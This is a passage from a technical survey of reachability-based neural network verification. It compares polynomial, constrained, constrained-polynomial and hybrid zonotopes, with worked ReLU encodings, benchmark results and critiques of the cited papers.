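Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They used regression to find quadratic fits in the first two layers, and used linear fits in the other four. If the enclosure was too loose to prove the property, the program split the set of inputs and tried again on each part. They compared its times with those of 13 tools from the 2021 and 2022 editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for open-loop verification, and ran it on the same machine.

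| Network | Property | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.31 s | 0.37 s (Cgdtest) |
| 2.3 | 4 | 0.16 s | 0.06 s (nnenum) |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0.32 s | 0.05 s (nnenum) |
| 4.5 | 4 | 0.16 s | 0.08 s (nnenum) |
| 5.6 | 3 | 0.43 s | 0.08 s (nnenum) |

Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest on one of the five network-property pairs, and nnenum was two to six times faster on the other four. Most of the remaining tools were slower than polynomial zonotopes, some by a factor of more than 100. These results support the claim by Kochdumper and colleagues, which is only that their method is about as fast as the best tool in the competition for some problems.

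Five pairs are too few to show much more. The 45 ACAS Xu networks each have several properties to check. Kochdumper and colleagues call their selection representative but do not say how they chose it, and the problems vary greatly in difficulty. Debona, one of the tools, needed 0.20 seconds for one of the five pairs and 111 seconds for another. The test is also a poor measure of how tight the enclosures are. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a program can quickly split the input set many times, and after enough splits even a loose method succeeds. The results include only total times, without the number of splits or a run with linear fits in every layer, so readers cannot tell how much the quadratic fits contributed.

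### Deciding where to use better polynomials

Using quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits after that was a manual choice. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates this choice. The program starts with linear fits for all neurons, computes the output set and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe outputs. If it does, the program raises the degree of the polynomials for some neurons and repeats the computation, without splitting the set. It stops when the overlap is gone, or returns UNKNOWN if the overlap remains after a maximum number of rounds.

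The program chooses neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to the looseness of the output. Each neuron's score is its error bound times its sensitivity, which is how strongly a small change at the neuron changes the outputs. To compute the sensitivity, the program takes a random point from the input set and multiplies the derivatives of all the layers from the neuron to the output, as in backpropagation. This gives one number per output, and the sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the vector of these numbers. Because the sensitivity comes from a single point, it is only approximate. A poor estimate can lead the program to improve the wrong neurons, but it cannot make the result invalid.

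Higher degrees introduce more products of factors, which makes the interval rule less accurate. Ladner and Althoff's program therefore stores each neuron's input bounds from all earlier rounds and uses the tightest. This is valid because the bounds from each round contain all inputs that the neuron can receive. The first round is especially useful because, with linear fits and a box of inputs, every set is an ordinary zonotope, for which the rule gives exact bounds.

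The number of generators limits how far the program can raise the degree. A polynomial of degree k turns h generators into roughly h^k, and Ladner and Althoff allow at most a million in their comparison of scores. A quadratic layer can therefore accept about 1,000 generators, a cubic layer about 100, and a layer of degree 5 only about 16. The program has to simplify the set to that size before the layer, and at some point this loses more accuracy than the better polynomial gains. Ladner and Althoff prove that the enclosure converges to the exact output set if the number of rounds and generators is unlimited and δ tends to zero, but their proof doesn't show how much computation is needed to get close.

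They compared six ways of scoring neurons on randomly generated sigmoid networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. For each of seven depths, they generated ten networks and recorded which score gave the output set with the smallest area. In the shallowest networks, with two layers of activation functions, sensitivity times error was best in only one of ten cases, while random scores were best in five. In networks with three to eight such layers, sensitivity times error was best in 52 of 60 cases, and the error bound alone was best in the other eight. This fits the purpose of the score, since an error in a deeper network passes through more layers where it can fade or grow.

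The method was up to a thousand times faster than a naive version, but that version raised the degree of every neuron in every round and had to split sets to get usable bounds. Ladner and Althoff also found that raising the degree for a whole layer usually worked better than raising it for selected neurons, so in practice the method is mostly a way of choosing which layers get higher-degree polynomials. The highest degree in a layer determines the number of generators, so raising the other neurons to that degree adds no more.

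One of two further tests on trained networks used a classifier of handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. The task is to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel of an image changes by up to 0.012. Ladner and Althoff took ten images for which the program could prove this with linear fits, and increased the allowed change for each until it no longer could. With refinement, the program still proved the property for all ten, in 48 seconds on average. For the six images they list, the increased limits range from 0.0125 to 0.0257. They do not report how large a change the program could handle with refinement, or how well refinement works on images for which linear fits fail even at 0.012.

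To prove that an image keeps its label, the program must show that the correct label's output exceeds all others. Ladner and Althoff subtract the outputs before computing bounds, so that shared factors can cancel. If the correct output is 1 + α and another is α, their ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 1] overlap, but the difference is always 1.

In the other test, which is closed-loop, a network controls a quadrotor, and the program must prove that the aircraft settles within a goal region in five seconds. With linear fits in all layers, the enclosure grew too large after a few time steps, and the program returned UNKNOWN after 15 seconds. With one round of refinement, which raised the degree in the first activation layer, it found a proof in 296 seconds. POLAR, which uses Taylor models and was the only other tool that Ladner and Althoff knew could solve this benchmark, took 1,533 seconds. Their program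 chose the degrees once, for the initial set, and kept them for the whole five seconds. This is only one benchmark, but it is stronger evidence for refinement than the digit test, because the same toolbox failed on the published problem without it.

### Newer polynomials and newer uses

Xie and Alanwar compared Chebyshev interpolation with Taylor expansion, keeping the rest of the program the same. For single layers of tanh neurons with random weights, Chebyshev's advantage grew as the neurons' input ranges widened. The Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one when the inputs extended 0.5 on either side of the centre, 3.1 times at 2, and 45.7 times at 6. Over two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. Chebyshev interpolation gave no gain for ReLU networks.

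The difference was much smaller in closed loops. On published benchmarks with sigmoid and tanh controllers, both methods proved every specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. The methods differed only after Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial sets far beyond the published ones. On TORA, a spring-mounted cart stabilised by a rotating weight, the Taylor method with a sigmoid controller could handle an initial set 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev method could handle one 102 times as wide. On systems with other smooth nonlinearities, the Chebyshev method's gain was typically between 7% and 22%. Xie and Alanwar report that the gain looked larger in their first experiments because their error bounds for the Taylor method were too loose.

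They compared Chebyshev interpolation with Taylor and Bernstein polynomials, but not with regression. Regression also fits the whole interval, so it already avoids the main weakness of the Taylor expansion. It is therefore unclear how much Chebyshev interpolation would add to the method of Kochdumper and colleagues. The clearest advantage of Chebyshev interpolation may be that its error bounds can be computed from formulas instead of thousands of samples.

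*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) extends the approach to networks built as analog circuits, whose behaviour varies with the manufacturing process. It encloses these variations in sets of matrices called matrix polynomial zonotopes, and covers ReLU networks first, then convolutional networks.

For open-loop verification, however, the developers of CORA have moved towards simpler sets. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that CORA's entry mainly used polynomial zonotopes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an entry that encloses the outputs in convex zonotopes, splits both inputs and neurons, and processes many of the resulting sets at once on a graphics processor. A likely reason is that splitting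 takes little enough computation to be practical when each set passes through the network only once. In a closed loop, every part would have to go through the network and the plant again in each control period, so a set that can take a curved shape without splitting is more useful there.

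## How do constrained zonotopes encode a network without splitting the set?

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy linear equations. It consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 and Aα = b,

where α is the list of factors, and each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, is one equation. The equations rule out some combinations of factors and so cut pieces off the zonotope. The set stays convex, so it cannot follow a curve as a polynomial zonotope does. But it can fit the graph of a single ReLU as tightly as any convex set, and the program needs only one set however many neurons are unstable.

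*Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) introduced the representation for estimating a system's state and detecting faults. Its first example has centre (0, 0), generators (1.5, 1), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and the equation α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = −1. Without the equation, the set would be a hexagon. The factors α₁, α₂ and α₃ each range from −1 to 1, so they fill a cube, and the equation keeps only a triangular slice of it with corners (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The generators map these corners to (2.5, 1.5), (−3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −2.5), so the constrained zonotope is the triangle with those corners. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent it, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and no triangle is symmetric about a point.

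### Turning inequalities into equations

A cut is an inequality, but the definition of a constrained zonotope allows only equations. A program therefore turns the cut into an equation by adding a slack factor that represents the difference between the two sides.

The parallelogram from the first section consists of the points (1 + 2α₁ + α₂, 1 + α₂), and its first coordinate ranges from −2 to 4. Suppose the program wants to keep only the points whose first coordinate is at most 1. It sets this coordinate equal to −0.5 − 1.5α₃, which covers exactly the range from −2 to 1. Rearranged, the equation is

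2α₁ + α₂ + 1.5α₃ = −1.5.

The generator of α₃ is zero, so this factor does not move the point. It only limits the choice of α₁ and α₂. The remaining part of the parallelogram has corners (−2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2).

Any bounded polytope can be written as a constrained zonotope. Scott and colleagues start with the polytope's inequalities and enclose it in a box, which is a zonotope. They then find a lower bound for the left side of each inequality and turn the inequality into an equation with one slack factor. Conversely, every constrained zonotope is a bounded polytope, so the two forms describe the same sets.

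Scott and colleagues argue that constrained zonotopes have an advantage over lists of faces because their equations restrict the factors rather than the points, so a linear map or a Minkowski sum leaves the equations unchanged. With a list of faces, a Minkowski sum or a map that drops a coordinate can require exponentially many new faces. Scott and colleagues consider ordinary polytope computations very demanding and numerically unstable above about five dimensions. They grant that some scepticism about the advantages of constrained zonotopes is healthy, since both forms store much the same inequalities.

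They prove that three operations are exact. In the table, Z has centre c and generator matrix G, and Y has centre d, generator matrix D and factors β.

| Operation | Centre and generators | Equations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map by a matrix R | Rc and RG | Unchanged |
| Minkowski sum of Z and Y | Adds the centres and joins the generators | Keeps both lists, each for its own factors |
| Intersection of Z and Y | Keeps those of Z and gives the factors of Y zero generators | Keeps both lists and adds c + Gα = d + Dβ |

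The equation added in the last row requires both descriptions to give the same point. In n dimensions, it adds n rows to the matrix A. Polynomial zonotopes lack this intersection operation, which is exact here even when the intersection has an irregular shape.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Let x be the input of a ReLU neuron and y its output, and suppose that x ranges over [−1, 1]. The graph consists of two segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (1, 1). The smallest convex set that contains them is the triangle with these three corners. Its sides give the inequalities

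y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The first two inequalities weaken the definition of the ReLU by requiring the output to be at least as large as both 0 and x, instead of equal to the larger of them. The third keeps the output on or below the line between the ends of the graph. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) credits this triangle relaxation to Ehlers (2017).

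To encode the triangle, set x = α₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5α₂. The range of α₂ already ensures that y lies between 0 and 1, so only two inequalities remain. In the triangle, y − x lies between 0 and 1, and (x + 1)/2 − y lies between 0 and 0.5. Setting the first difference equal to 0.5 + 0.5α₃ and the second to 0.25 + 0.25α₄ gives

0.5α₂ − α₁ − 0.5α₃ = 0,

0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ − 0.25α₄ = 0.25.

All three corners satisfy these equations with factors in the allowed range:

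| Corner (x, y) | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The point (0, 0.75), which lies above the triangle, would need α₄ = −2, so the encoding excludes it.

For a general unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the program writes y = u/2 + (u/2)α₂ and uses the equations

y − x = −(l/2)(1 + α₃),

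u(x − l)/(u − l) − y = −ul/(2(u − l)) · (1 + α₄).

The input x is now the combination of earlier factors that the previous layer produced. The triangle has area −lu/2, which is half the area of the usual zonotope band for any l and u.

Other encodings of the same triangle use different numbers of factors. A plain zonotope adds one generator per unstable neuron, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), following Lemesle and colleagues (2024), keeps this generator and adds the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. On [−1, 1], the zonotope is y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β, whose upper edge is already the triangle's third side. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, instead write y = uα₂ and need a further equation to exclude the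 negative outputs this allows.

| Encoding of an unstable neuron | New factors | New conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain zonotope (looser) | 1 | None |
| Triangle with inequalities | 1 | 2 inequalities |
| Triangle with the two equations above | 3 | 2 equations |
| Triangle as in Zhang and Xu | 4 | 3 equations |

In each case the set grows by a fixed amount per unstable neuron, and the program still has only one set.

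### From one neuron to a layer

Two ReLU neurons with inputs z and −z, for z in [−2, 2], have output pairs (y₁, y₂) that form an L. Encoding each neuron with a triangle gives y₁ ≤ (z + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (2 − z)/2, and adding these inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. The encoded outputs therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is the smallest convex set containing the L.

If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, the triangle gives the exact range, [−2, 2], which neither the plain nor the polynomial zonotope did. But the triangle still contains the impossible point (1, 1), which the polynomial zonotope excludes. Neither set contains the other, so the more useful one depends on where the unsafe outputs lie.

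Combining the triangles for single neurons does not always give the smallest convex set for a whole layer. Suppose two neurons receive the same input x in [−1, 1]. Their true outputs are always equal, but the encoding gives each neuron its own slack factors, so at x = 0 it allows one output to be 0 and the other 0.5. If a later neuron subtracts them, the computed range is [−0.5, 0.5] instead of 0. The plain zonotope gives the same range, so the extra equations do not tighten it here. Quadratic fits give a narrower range because the two neurons share the same polynomial, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves only the error terms. With the fit 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, the range is [−0.25, 0.25].

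### The cost of linear programs

Adding absolute values gives the exact range of a plain zonotope. For a constrained zonotope, this method ignores the equations, so the bounds are valid but often loose. In the example with the L, it bounds y₁ + y₂ by [0, 4], while the true range is [0, 2].

Computing exact bounds on a constrained zonotope requires solving linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A box around an n-dimensional set takes 2n linear programs, one for each end of each coordinate's range (Rego, Raffo and colleagues, 2019, *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation*).

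Checking whether a set is empty also takes a linear program, which minimizes the largest absolute entry of α subject to Aα = b. If the minimum is more than 1, no allowed choice of factors satisfies the equations, so the set is empty. To check a reachable set against an unsafe set, a verifier applies this test to their intersection. Testing whether a point belongs to a set works the same way, with additional equations that fix the point. For (0, 0.75) in the triangle example, the minimum is 2, so the point is outside.

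For example, a small controller might have two inputs, two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each, and one output. The program needs two bounds per neuron to decide which neurons are unstable and to build their triangles, so it solves 40 linear programs per control period. In the first period, 20 are enough if the initial set is a box, because the first layer's inputs then form an ordinary zonotope. Each unsafe set adds one emptiness test per period.

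The linear programs also get larger. If all 20 neurons are unstable, Zhang and Xu's encoding adds 80 factors and 60 equations in each period. Over the cruise-control benchmark's 50 periods, bounding the neurons takes 1,980 linear programs, and the last ones have nearly 4,000 factors and 3,000 equations. Practical implementations therefore replace the set with a simpler one from time to time. They can also compute the faster bounds first and skip the linear programs for any neuron that those bounds show to be stable.

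*Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn, 2025) reports that sets of this size, with hundreds or thousands of factors and equations, often arise in practice. Its method makes the linear programs easier to solve without making the sets smaller. For a linear plant with known limits on its state, the standard method expresses each new state through the factors of all earlier steps, so the number of nonzero entries in A grows with the square of the number of steps. The paper's method gives each new state its own factors and stores the plant's dynamics as equations that connect it only to the step before. This doesn't change the numbers of factors and equations, but the number of nonzero entries grows only in proportion to the number of steps, which suits solvers that skip zeros. The paper applies the method to predictive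 control, state estimation and safety verification, not to neural network controllers.

### Closing the loop

Zhang and Xu apply constrained zonotopes to a ReLU controller in a loop with a plant. The plant runs in discrete time without disturbance and follows x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are now the plant's matrices and the controller sets u(t) from x(t). Their results therefore cover only the states at the sampling times, not what a continuous plant does in between.

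The program first passes the state set through the network, using a triangle for each unstable neuron. The resulting input set still contains the factors of the state set, followed by new ones. To compute the next state, the program adds A times each state generator to B times the input generator with the same factor. It does not form a Minkowski sum, which would treat the state and the input as unrelated.

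Shared factors alone do not make the result exact. Suppose a plant has one state x, which starts in [−1, 1], the controller computes u = −ReLU(x), and the next state is x + u. The true next state is x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, so it lies in [−1, 0]. A plain zonotope with shared factors gives [−1, 0.5]. The constrained zonotope gives exactly [−1, 0], because x − y, where y is the neuron's output, equals −1, 0 and 0 at the three corners of the triangle. In the next period, the neuron is stable under the exact range and needs no further approximation, but it is still unstable under the plain zonotope's range.

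With one enclosure per time step, checking T steps against N unsafe sets takes N · T emptiness tests. The system is safe at those steps if every tested set is empty.

Zhang and Xu also describe an exact version for linear plants, which does split the set, at zero for each unstable neuron. It adapts an earlier algorithm for star sets. The reachable set is then a union of constrained zonotopes, and the emptiness tests give a definite answer.

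They tested both versions on a double integrator, whose states are position and velocity and whose input is acceleration. The controller was a three-layer ReLU network, the initial set was [2.5, 3.0] × [−0.25, 0.25], and the analysis covered five steps. They compared these versions with Reach-LP, which bounds the network with linear functions, and Reach-SDP, which uses quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming. Reach-LP and Reach-SDP each also have a version that splits the initial set. The error is the relative difference in size between the enclosure and the exact set at the last step.

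| Method | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained zonotopes, exact with splitting | 1.214 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangles | 0.320 s | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 s | 330 |
| Reach-LP with a split initial set | 0.891 s | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with a split initial set | 2,048.89 s | 11 |

The triangle version took about a third of the time of the split version of Reach-LP, and its error was more than 20 times smaller. Both versions with constrained zonotopes proved that the system avoids a given unsafe region, while the enclosures from the other methods were too loose to prove it. Taken as a ratio, the triangle version's error of 0.8 means that its enclosure is 80% larger than the exact set after only five steps, so Zhang and Xu are generous in calling its loss of accuracy slight.

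The test is also weak evidence of how much time triangles save on harder problems. The exact version took less than four times as long, because a small network produces few pieces in five steps. The advantage of a single set should grow with the size of the network and the number of steps, but the linear programs also get larger.

For nonlinear plants, Zhang and Xu replace Ax(t) with a twice continuously differentiable function f(x(t)). The image of a constrained zonotope under f is usually not a polytope, so they linearise f around a point and use interval bounds on its second derivatives to enclose the remaining error in another constrained zonotope. This error set has its own factors, so the error's dependence on the state is lost. Rego and colleagues had earlier developed similar enclosures for state estimation.

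The nonlinear example is a Duffing oscillator, in which one equation contains the cube of a state. Zhang and Xu computed its reachable sets for only two time steps, which is too few to show how the linearisation errors build up. Their enclosures contained the 1,000 sampled trajectories, as they should, and looked tighter than those of a method based on quadratic optimisation, but Zhang and Xu give no numbers to compare. Equations on the factors also cannot remove the empty space inside a curve, such as the arc of the car's end points in the first section.

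### Exact images and training

*Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) had already used constrained zonotopes for ReLU networks, but it represented the output exactly, as a union of sets. For a layer of n neurons, its formula makes one constrained zonotope for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. For each combination, the formula intersects the input set with the matching half-spaces and then sets the inactive outputs to zero.

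Most of these pieces can be empty. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a network with two inputs has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, so the formula yields 1,024 pieces. But ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur on more than a line or a point. They note that a program can discard empty pieces after each layer.

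Their printed formula is exact only for unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 + α₁, which ranges from 2 to 4. The piece in which this neuron is inactive should be empty, but the formula gives the equation α₁ − α₂ = −2, which has the solution α₁ = −1, α₂ = 1. The formula therefore adds the output 0, which the neuron never produces. Zhang and Xu avoid this problem because they cut the set only at unstable neurons.

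Chung and colleagues wanted to train safe networks, not only verify finished ones. The emptiness test returns a number that measures how far the output set is from being clear of the unsafe set. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights using the derivative of this number with respect to them. In the example, the network had to approximate a function with two outputs while keeping its outputs out of a square with corners (1, 1) and (2, 2). Training succeeded, but the constraint raised the average squared error from 0.0039 to 0.0127 and the time for 1,000 iterations from half a second to about five hours. The implementation used only 1–5% of the graphics processor, so better code would have helped, but Chung and colleagues attribute the long running time to the exponentially growing number of sets. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*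 (2025) replaces the union with a single hybrid zonotope, in which some factors can take only the values −1 and 1.

### Constraints from the output back to the input

Every layer keeps the original factors, so an equation or inequality on a network's output also restricts its input. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use this property for open-loop verification in *Out of the Shadows*. They describe a zonotope as the shadow of a cube of factors, where a network changes the shadow but not the cube.

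In one example, the first output is 1 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂, and values of at least 1.5 are unsafe. The output is therefore unsafe only if α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1. This condition holds on an eighth of the square of input factors, so one pass through the network proves the other seven eighths of the inputs safe. The program adds the condition to the input set and repeats the computation on the smaller set, where the approximations are tighter. If approximation errors contribute to the output, the program first relaxes the condition by their largest possible effect, so it never discards an unsafe input.

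Koller and colleagues combine this refinement with splitting to reduce the number of parts the program has to check. Their method uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once. However, the refined set covers only the inputs that might be unsafe, so a closed-loop program cannot use that set's image as the complete reachable set for the next control period.

Later work on closed loops has moved towards hybrid zonotopes. Zhang and Xu extended their method in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022). The extended method represents the exact reachable set without a list of separate pieces, but checking the set requires mixed-integer programs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses hybrid zonotopes for recurrent networks.

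## Can one set be both nonconvex and constrained?

A polynomial zonotope can be nonconvex, but its intersection with another set need not be a polynomial zonotope. A constrained zonotope allows exact intersections but is always convex. In 2020, Kochdumper and Althoff combined the two by requiring the factors of a polynomial zonotope to satisfy polynomial equations. Hybrid zonotopes instead keep the linear equations of a constrained zonotope and restrict some factors to the values −1 and 1. Both constructions can describe the exact output of a ReLU network as a single set, but checking that set can take exponential time.

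### Polynomial equations on the factors

A constrained polynomial zonotope consists of all points

c + m₁g₁ + … + m_h g_h, with k₁a₁ + … + k_q a_q = b,

where every m and every k is a product of powers of the factors, and every factor lies between −1 and 1. The vectors g are the generators, and the vectors a and b define the equations. One exponent matrix stores the powers in the m's and another stores those in the k's. If every product is a single factor, the set is an ordinary constrained zonotope.

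Intersection works as it does for constrained zonotopes, by adding equations that make both descriptions give the same point. For example, to intersect the arc (α, α²) with the line where the second coordinate is ¼, the program writes the relevant part of the line as (β, ¼), with β between −1 and 1, and adds the equations α = β and α² = ¼. The first equation only sets β equal to α, so the program can drop both β and that equation. The remaining equation, α² = ¼, has the solutions α = −½ and α = ½, so the intersection is the two points (−½, ¼) and (½, ¼). To keep the part of the arc on or above the line instead, the program uses α² = 0.625 + 0.375β, which allows α² to range from ¼ to 1.

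Equations of this kind can also describe a ReLU exactly. Kochdumper and Althoff do not apply their sets to neural networks, but consider the points

x = ½(α₁ − α₂), y = ½(1 + α₁), with α₁ + α₂ + α₁α₂ = −1.

The equation is the same as (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂) = 0, so α₁ or α₂ must be −1. If α₁ = −1, then y = 0 and x ranges from −1 to 0. If α₂ = −1, then y = x and both range from 0 to 1. Together, these two segments are exactly the ReLU's graph on [−1, 1].

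Kochdumper and Althoff give a formula for each of the seven operations in the table. Of the ten set representations they compare, only constrained polynomial zonotopes have a formula for all seven. The computational complexities hold if the numbers of factors, generators and equations grow in proportion to the dimension n.

| Operation | What the program does | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map to w dimensions | Multiplies the centre and generators, keeps the equations | O(wn²) |
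| Minkowski sum | Adds the centres, joins the generators and equations | O(n) |
| Cartesian product | Stacks the two descriptions | O(1) |
| Convex hull of two sets | Adds a factor that moves between them | O(n²) |
| Quadratic map to w dimensions | Multiplies every pair of generators, keeps the equations | O(n³(w + log n)) |
| Intersection | Adds n equations | O(n² log n) |
| Union | Adds two factors and two equations | O(n³ log n) |

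The union's two new factors, s and t, select one of the two sets. They satisfy st = 1, so both are 1 or both are −1. The centre becomes ½(c₁ + c₂) + ½s(c₁ − c₂), which is c₁ for s = 1 and c₂ for s = −1. The other new equation forces the factors of the unselected set to zero. It uses sums of squares, which are zero only if every factor in them is zero, and multiplies the squares from one set by those from the other. For two sets with 20 factors each, this equation already has 882 terms, so repeated unions soon become unwieldy.

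The only numerical example in the paper maps a triangle through a function that follows one formula above the parabola x₂ = ½x₁² and another below it. The program intersects the triangle with each region and replaces both formulas with second-order Taylor polynomials plus bounds on their errors. Then it maps the two pieces and takes the union of the results. This took 0.63 seconds, and the plotted enclosure is tight. But the example has only two dimensions and one step, and it includes no safety check.

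### Easy to write down, hard to check

The table covers only the computation needed to construct a set. To prove safety, a verifier must also show that the equations for the intersection with the unsafe set have no solution in the allowed range. For a constrained zonotope, it can check this with a linear program. Polynomial equations can have solutions in several separate places, and a numerical solver that searches from one starting point may miss them all, so failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists.

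No clever choice of solver removes this difficulty in general. Take four factors with αᵢ² = 1, so that each is −1 or 1, and add the equation

3α₁ + 5α₂ + 6α₃ + 8α₄ = 0.

A solution divides the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 into two groups with equal sums, here 3 + 8 and 5 + 6. The same construction works for any list of n whole numbers and needs only n factors and n + 1 equations. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete, so testing a constrained polynomial zonotope for emptiness is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of either problem in polynomial time.

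Bounding the set has the same problem. A program can ignore the equations and use the interval rule for polynomial zonotopes, but this loses the effect of the intersection. For the arc with α² = ¼, it returns the box around the whole arc, [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. A better method first uses the equation to narrow the range of α to [−½, ½], which gives the box [−½, ½] × [0, ¼]. To separate the two points, the program has to split the range of α at zero and narrow each half again. Splitting the ranges of p factors once each produces 2^p parts, so the exponential growth that a single set was supposed to avoid can return when the program checks the set.

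### Testing whether one set contains another

*Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican, 2026) proposes a test for whether one constrained polynomial zonotope lies inside another. A verifier could use it to prove that a system reaches its goal. The test looks for coefficients that express the inner set's centre, generators and constraint equations in terms of those of the outer set. Another condition is meant to ensure that the outer set's factors can produce these coefficients while staying between −1 and 1, and it uses logarithms of absolute values to turn products of powers into sums.

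The test gave the right answer for all six ordered pairs of three differently scaled versions of a set, taking 0.58 to 1.34 seconds per pair. CORA's own containment function took 9 to 11 seconds per pair and did not confirm any of the three true inclusions.

The conditions printed by Gheorghe and colleagues can hold even when the inclusion is false, although the paper calls them sufficient. For example, let the inner set consist of the values α and the outer set of the values α², with α in [−1, 1]. Both have centre 0 and generator 1, so the conditions hold, but [−1, 1] does not lie inside [0, 1]. The proof takes absolute values and loses the sign, so to reproduce a negative value, the outer set would need a factor whose square is negative. The six tests could not reveal this because all three sets have the same exponents and differ only by positive scaling. For constrained zonotopes, where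 every exponent is 1, the conditions become linear and the problem disappears. For the polynomial case, a verifier should not rely on the printed test, because a false acceptance would lead to a false proof, whereas the question only stays open when CORA fails to confirm an inclusion.

### Factors with two values

*Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) introduced hybrid zonotopes for systems that switch between different linear dynamics. Fixing the value of every binary (two-valued) factor leaves an ordinary constrained zonotope, so a set with N binary factors is a union of up to 2^N constrained zonotopes. Some combinations of binary values may leave no solution to the constraint equations, as in an example with three binary factors where one of the eight pieces is empty.

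A binary factor can be written as an ordinary factor δ with the constraint δ² = 1, so every hybrid zonotope is also a constrained polynomial zonotope. The reverse is not true, because a hybrid zonotope is a finite union of polytopes, which has only flat faces and cannot represent the arc (α, α²) exactly. But hybrid zonotopes are linear apart from their binary factors, so established solvers can handle them.

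The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, so one binary factor is enough. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, build the graph from parallelograms. On the input range [−1, 1], a fixed parallelogram has the corners (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the ReLU's graph forms two of its sides. A movable parallelogram of the same shape has its centre at δ(1, ½). For δ = −1, the two parallelograms meet only in the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). For δ = 1, they meet only in the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Their intersection is therefore the exact graph:

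x = ½α₁ + ½α₂, y = ½ + ½α₁,

with α₁ + α₂ = α₃ + α₄ + 2δ and 1 + α₁ = α₃ + δ.

This takes four continuous factors, one binary factor δ and two equations. If δ may take any value between −1 and 1 and nothing else changes, the intersection becomes the triangle relaxation from the previous section, which is the tightest convex enclosure of the exact graph.

### From a neuron to a closed loop

To represent a whole network, Ortiz and colleagues add one equation per neuron to connect the neurons. A network with N neurons then needs 4N continuous factors, N binary factors and 3N equations. The resulting set contains every input paired with its output, so the program can build it once and intersect it with a new state set in each control period. For a discrete-time linear plant, this gives the exact reachable set at every step. If the plant has n state variables, each step adds the network's factors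 again, plus n + 3N equations.

Ortiz and colleagues tested this on a double integrator with a controller of 12 neurons. After five steps, the set has 242 continuous factors, 60 binary factors and 190 equations. The binary factors have 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18, but only eight satisfy the equations, each corresponding to a different sequence of linear control laws. The plot shows the final states inside the goal square. They explain how a mixed-integer program could prove this, but do not report how long the solver takes.

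Zhang and Xu had already computed exact reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes, but their sets grow much faster than those of Ortiz and colleagues. For each unstable neuron, Zhang and Xu's program splits the set and then takes the union of the two parts. Both parts carry copies of all the earlier factors, so in the worst case each neuron doubles the number of binary factors and adds one. If the initial set has no binary factors, ten unstable neurons can produce 1,023, whereas the encoding of Ortiz and colleagues needs ten.

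### The cost of the solver

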